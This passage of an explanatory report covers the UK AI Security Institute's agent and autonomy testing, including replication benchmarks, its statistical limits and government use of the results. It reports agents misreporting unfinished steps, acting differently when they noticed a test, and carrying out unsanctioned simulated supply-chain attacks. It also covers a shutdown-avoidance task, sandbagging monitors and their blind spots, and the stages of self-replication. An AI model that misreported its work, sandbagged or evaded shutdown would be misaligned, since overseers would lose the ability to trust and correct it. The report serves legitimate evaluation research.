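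In some runs, faulty instructions had also made the task seem unsolvable within its limits. The standard's requirement to prove that a task is solvable might have caught this, but it wouldn't have been enough, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

Anthropic found a related problem in four other incidents, all in tests built by one outside partner. The testers had told Anthropic's model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

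The institute said it would build finer network controls into its cyber exercises, monitor agents as they worked, and make staff justify any internet access. Limits on access could lower scores if they keep an agent from tools that a real attacker would have. But they are workable for at least some cyber tests, since agents in the experiments behind the 2025 transcript review could reach only websites on an approved list.

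## What the tests found and how government used them

The institute published its first test results, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, on 20 May 2024, about six months before the team had a written standard. The results cover five publicly available models under the code names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The institute's *Fourth progress report*, published the same day, lists Autonomous Systems among the four areas tested, so the agent tasks were very probably the work of the team that Cooney was leading by that December.

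### Short and long tasks in 2024

Most of the agent tasks involved software. An expert could finish a short one, such as repairing a fault on a Linux machine, in under an hour, but might need between four and 20 hours for a long one, such as building a web app. The agents had a command line, Python and tools for editing files.

Purple and Blue completed between 20% and 40% of the short tasks. They completed none of the long ones, with five attempts at each version. Green completed less than 10% of the short tasks, and the testers did not try it on the long ones. The institute concluded that no current model could manage long tasks. That was probably true, but the institute had published long-task results for only two of the five models.

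On short tasks, the models often made small mistakes, such as syntax errors in their code. On long tasks, they planned well at first but then failed to test their work properly or correct early mistakes. They sometimes reported finishing a step they had not finished. A better scaffold, the software around the models, might have prevented some of these failures. The institute's own scaffold scored 25% on GAIA, a public set of questions for AI assistants, when the best scaffold scored 32%.

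In late 2024 the institute worked with its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, to test two models before their release. Each institute ran its own tests. One model was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that it succeeded on 66% of the UK institute's software tasks, compared with 64% for the version released in June. It improved much more on general reasoning, from 29% to 47%.

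The new Claude succeeded only 5% of the time on machine learning, the subject closest to AI research. That figure came from just two kinds of task, finding the bugs in a model's training run and writing an efficient program to remove duplicates from a large dataset. The second would take an expert about six hours, and Claude failed every attempt at it. It tried more approaches than the other models did, but never tested a program on a small part of the data first. Purple and Blue had shown much the same weakness in May.

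The British testers also admitted that they had not run some tasks the intended number of times and may have counted some technical faults as the agent's failures.

The other model was OpenAI's o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that it succeeded on 50% of the British software tasks, compared with Claude's 67%. Both models scored 2% on machine learning. o1 could sometimes do tasks of an hour or more, but not reliably. It succeeded in 12% of single attempts at these tasks, and with ten attempts at each, it solved half of them at least once.

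Those scores may understate o1's abilities. The early version the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output, and the testers had to add ways for it to recover from errors. On one set of exercises with some deliberately faulty tools, o1 scored 24% and Claude scored 72%.

In one of the o1 tests, called Avoid Shutdown, the agent had to make sure that a program would write a particular value to a file after the agent had stopped, even if an adversary tried to end the program. Claude succeeded in 21% of attempts and o1 in 11%. The testers had told the models to do this, so the scores are evidence of a modest ability, but they don't show whether either model would resist being switched off.

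Claude was tested in both rounds, which gives a rough check on how stable the scores were. Its average score on software tasks barely changed, although the mix of tasks was different. But on one programming task of about an hour, its score rose from 20% in the first report to 60% in the second. The testers had adjusted the agent between rounds, and with so few attempts, luck may explain some of the difference.

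### The Frontier AI Trends Report

By December 2025 the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, and it published the combined results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute reported that in late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and that by mid-2025 they completed over 40%.

Scores on simplified replication tests rose even more. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. The models did best at the early stages of replication, getting money and computing power, but struggled to install a working copy on another machine and keep it running.

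The weak stages matter a great deal because an agent has to get through every stage to replicate, so an average score of 60% does not mean a 60% chance of replicating. In the real world, the agent would also have to avoid being noticed. The tests were easier than the real actions they imitated, so the institute was cautious about even a perfect score.

Chance also affects the results. The institute normally ran each task ten times per model. If a model passes four of ten attempts at a task, the standard error, which indicates how far chance could shift the result, is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 10), or about 15 percentage points. The model's true success rate could easily be 25% or 55%.

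Averaging over many tasks helps, but the choice of tasks then becomes a source of error. The institute estimated this error by treating each task's success rate as one observation and dividing the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of tasks. If a model always passed seven of 11 tasks and always failed the other four, its average would be 64%, with a standard error of about 15 points. The rise from under 5% to over 60% is far too large to be explained by the choice of tasks, but a ten-point gap between two models could well be.

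The standard error does not account for mistakes in experts' estimates of how long each software task would take a person. If those estimates were too high, some "hour-long" tasks were really shorter. The category also had no upper limit on task length, so a model could score 40% mostly by completing the tasks closest to an hour.

Other flaws would have made progress look slower than it was. For some models released before 2025, the institute tested a later version but plotted the score at the original release date. If the later version was better, the early scores on the graph were too high.

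The institute found no evidence that models tried to replicate without being told to. It also looked for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly in a test. An automated monitor searched more than 2,700 transcripts and found no stated intention to underperform, though in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently. The search could not rule out sandbagging, since a model might do it without stating that intention. Models could sandbag when the institute asked them to.

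These were results for the whole institute. The replication benchmark has the clearest link to Cooney's team, because UK AISI filed the benchmark's announcement of 22 April 2025 under Autonomous Systems. The software results came from the institute's "autonomy evaluations", so the team probably contributed to those too. Neither link shows who tested any particular model.

### Results in late 2026

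By late 2026, an hour-long task was no longer much of a challenge for the best AI models. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The institute's longest tasks in May 2024 took a person 20 hours, and Purple and Blue had failed all of them.

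Models did worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing evaluations was a large part of the work of Cooney's team, so at least that part was still hard to automate.

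The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. METR measures a task's difficulty by the average time of the people who completed it, and treats that average as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 27-hour figure could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

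A more basic complaint is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google used AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizon was 33 times OpenAI's observed horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam's projections start from models' scores on other benchmarks, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation rather than from METR's tests. Even so, a gap that size is a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of ordinary office work. The AI Security Institute also calls its own time horizons for cyber tasks inexact, because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly but easily complete others that people find hard.

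METR produced more direct evidence on self-improvement, one of the team's original subjects. It studied AI research at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR thinks AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the speed-up. The published study was heavily redacted, so outsiders could not check all of the reasoning. Two years earlier, the institute's best result on machine-learning tasks had been 5%.

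The institute's joint cyber and autonomy team was by then publishing mostly on hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder networks. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for the hardest, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did.

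The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was actively defending the network. A set-up error also gave the agents more access at the start than the testers intended. Even so, the result is strong evidence that agents can carry out a long, unfamiliar task alone. It is weaker evidence about replication, which also requires an agent to get money and keep its copies running.

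### How the results reached government

For its first two years, the institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Most briefings were therefore private, and there is better public evidence of who had access to the results than of how they used them.

The institute had good access to government. By May 2024 its advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser. By December 2025 Jade Leung, one of the people in charge of the testing, was both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. UK AISI's *Expression of Interest* advertises "direct lines to No. 10", and Leung's two jobs make this claim plausible.

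The Chancellor announced in the 2024 Budget that the institute had tested a frontier model before its release. The government announced the *Frontier AI Trends Report* in a press release of 18 December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In the press release, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the report put "evidence, not speculation" at the centre of the government's thinking about AI, and Leung called it the most robust public evidence from any government body of how fast frontier AI was advancing. Neither named a decision that the results had changed, and according to the press release, the report was not meant to recommend policy.

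On one point, the press release also made a much broader claim than the report. The institute had found no spontaneous replication or sandbagging, but the government wrote that no model in the tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". That did not stay true for long. The cyber-testing incident of July 2026 was a clear counterexample, and that September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models.

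The clearest public case of a government body acting on a result came in December 2026, after an AI model beat the institute's hardest test network. The National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises the public on computer security, said organisations must reassess their resilience now, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The centre had advised the institute on its harder networks, so it already knew the work and needed little persuading. Its warning was about hacking, and there is no equally clear public example for replication or self-improvement.

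### Other countries and the developers

The institute's influence on testing abroad is better documented. In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed to make their institutes' tests compatible, and the reports on Claude and o1 followed within the year. For those reports the American testers converted a public set of machine-learning tasks to run in Inspect, the British institute's software. A foreign government's use of Inspect in its own published tests is much better evidence of influence than a partnership announcement.

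The institute also took part in a series of joint exercises with other governments. The third, published in July 2025, was about agents, and the institute said the aim was common best practice for testing them. Britain led the work on cybersecurity, and Singapore the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The other participants were Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya and South Korea.

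The institute also provided the secretariat for the first international scientific report on AI safety, the forerunner of the International AI Safety Report 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, and 30 countries sent representatives. As secretariat, the institute helped organise the evidence, but that alone doesn't show that its test results shaped the conclusions.

The two institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their first findings before the models came out, early enough for the companies to act on them. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, a source outside government, confirms that the joint testing took place, but it is not evidence that Anthropic changed the model or its release plans. The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that either model was safe or fit to release.

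The government says that companies have fixed vulnerabilities with the institute's help. It cites the time experts needed to get round a model's safety rules, which rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. This result concerns safeguards against misuse and doesn't show whether any developer changed its plans because of an autonomy test.

### What outsiders can check

Critics object that the institute sees only what companies choose to show it. An Effective Altruism Forum post on the June 2024 version of *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argues that Anthropic probably gave the institute only shallow access, since the company would have advertised deeper access. Testers with shallow access might miss dangerous abilities that users would eventually find with much more time and better techniques.

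The post infers this from what Anthropic left out, so it isn't strong evidence about that test. The institute had deeper access in some later cases. OpenAI supplied a version of o1 without all of its planned safeguards, and the 2026 cyber tests ran with safeguards off. But companies still gave access voluntarily and could refuse the next request. The institute therefore has some reason to avoid upsetting the companies it tests, whether or not this has ever affected what it published.

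Outsiders also can't repeat much of the work. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* does not name the models behind its results, so readers can't tell which two passed 60% on the replication tests or ask their developers about it. It also leaves out the methods for high-risk tests, to prevent misuse. The AI Security Institute says it can't publish all of its methods and research aims because its work is too sensitive.

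That is a good reason to withhold the details of replication tests, since a full description could help someone make a system replicate, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the details of ordinary software tasks. In the o1 report, the institute listed its tasks with a short description of each, the scores of four named models and the standard errors, so readers could see where the averages came from.

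For the sensitive tests, the institute could let trusted outsiders check the work in confidence. In May 2024 it said it was building an external panel to review future publications, in addition to checks by its own research directors and government experts.
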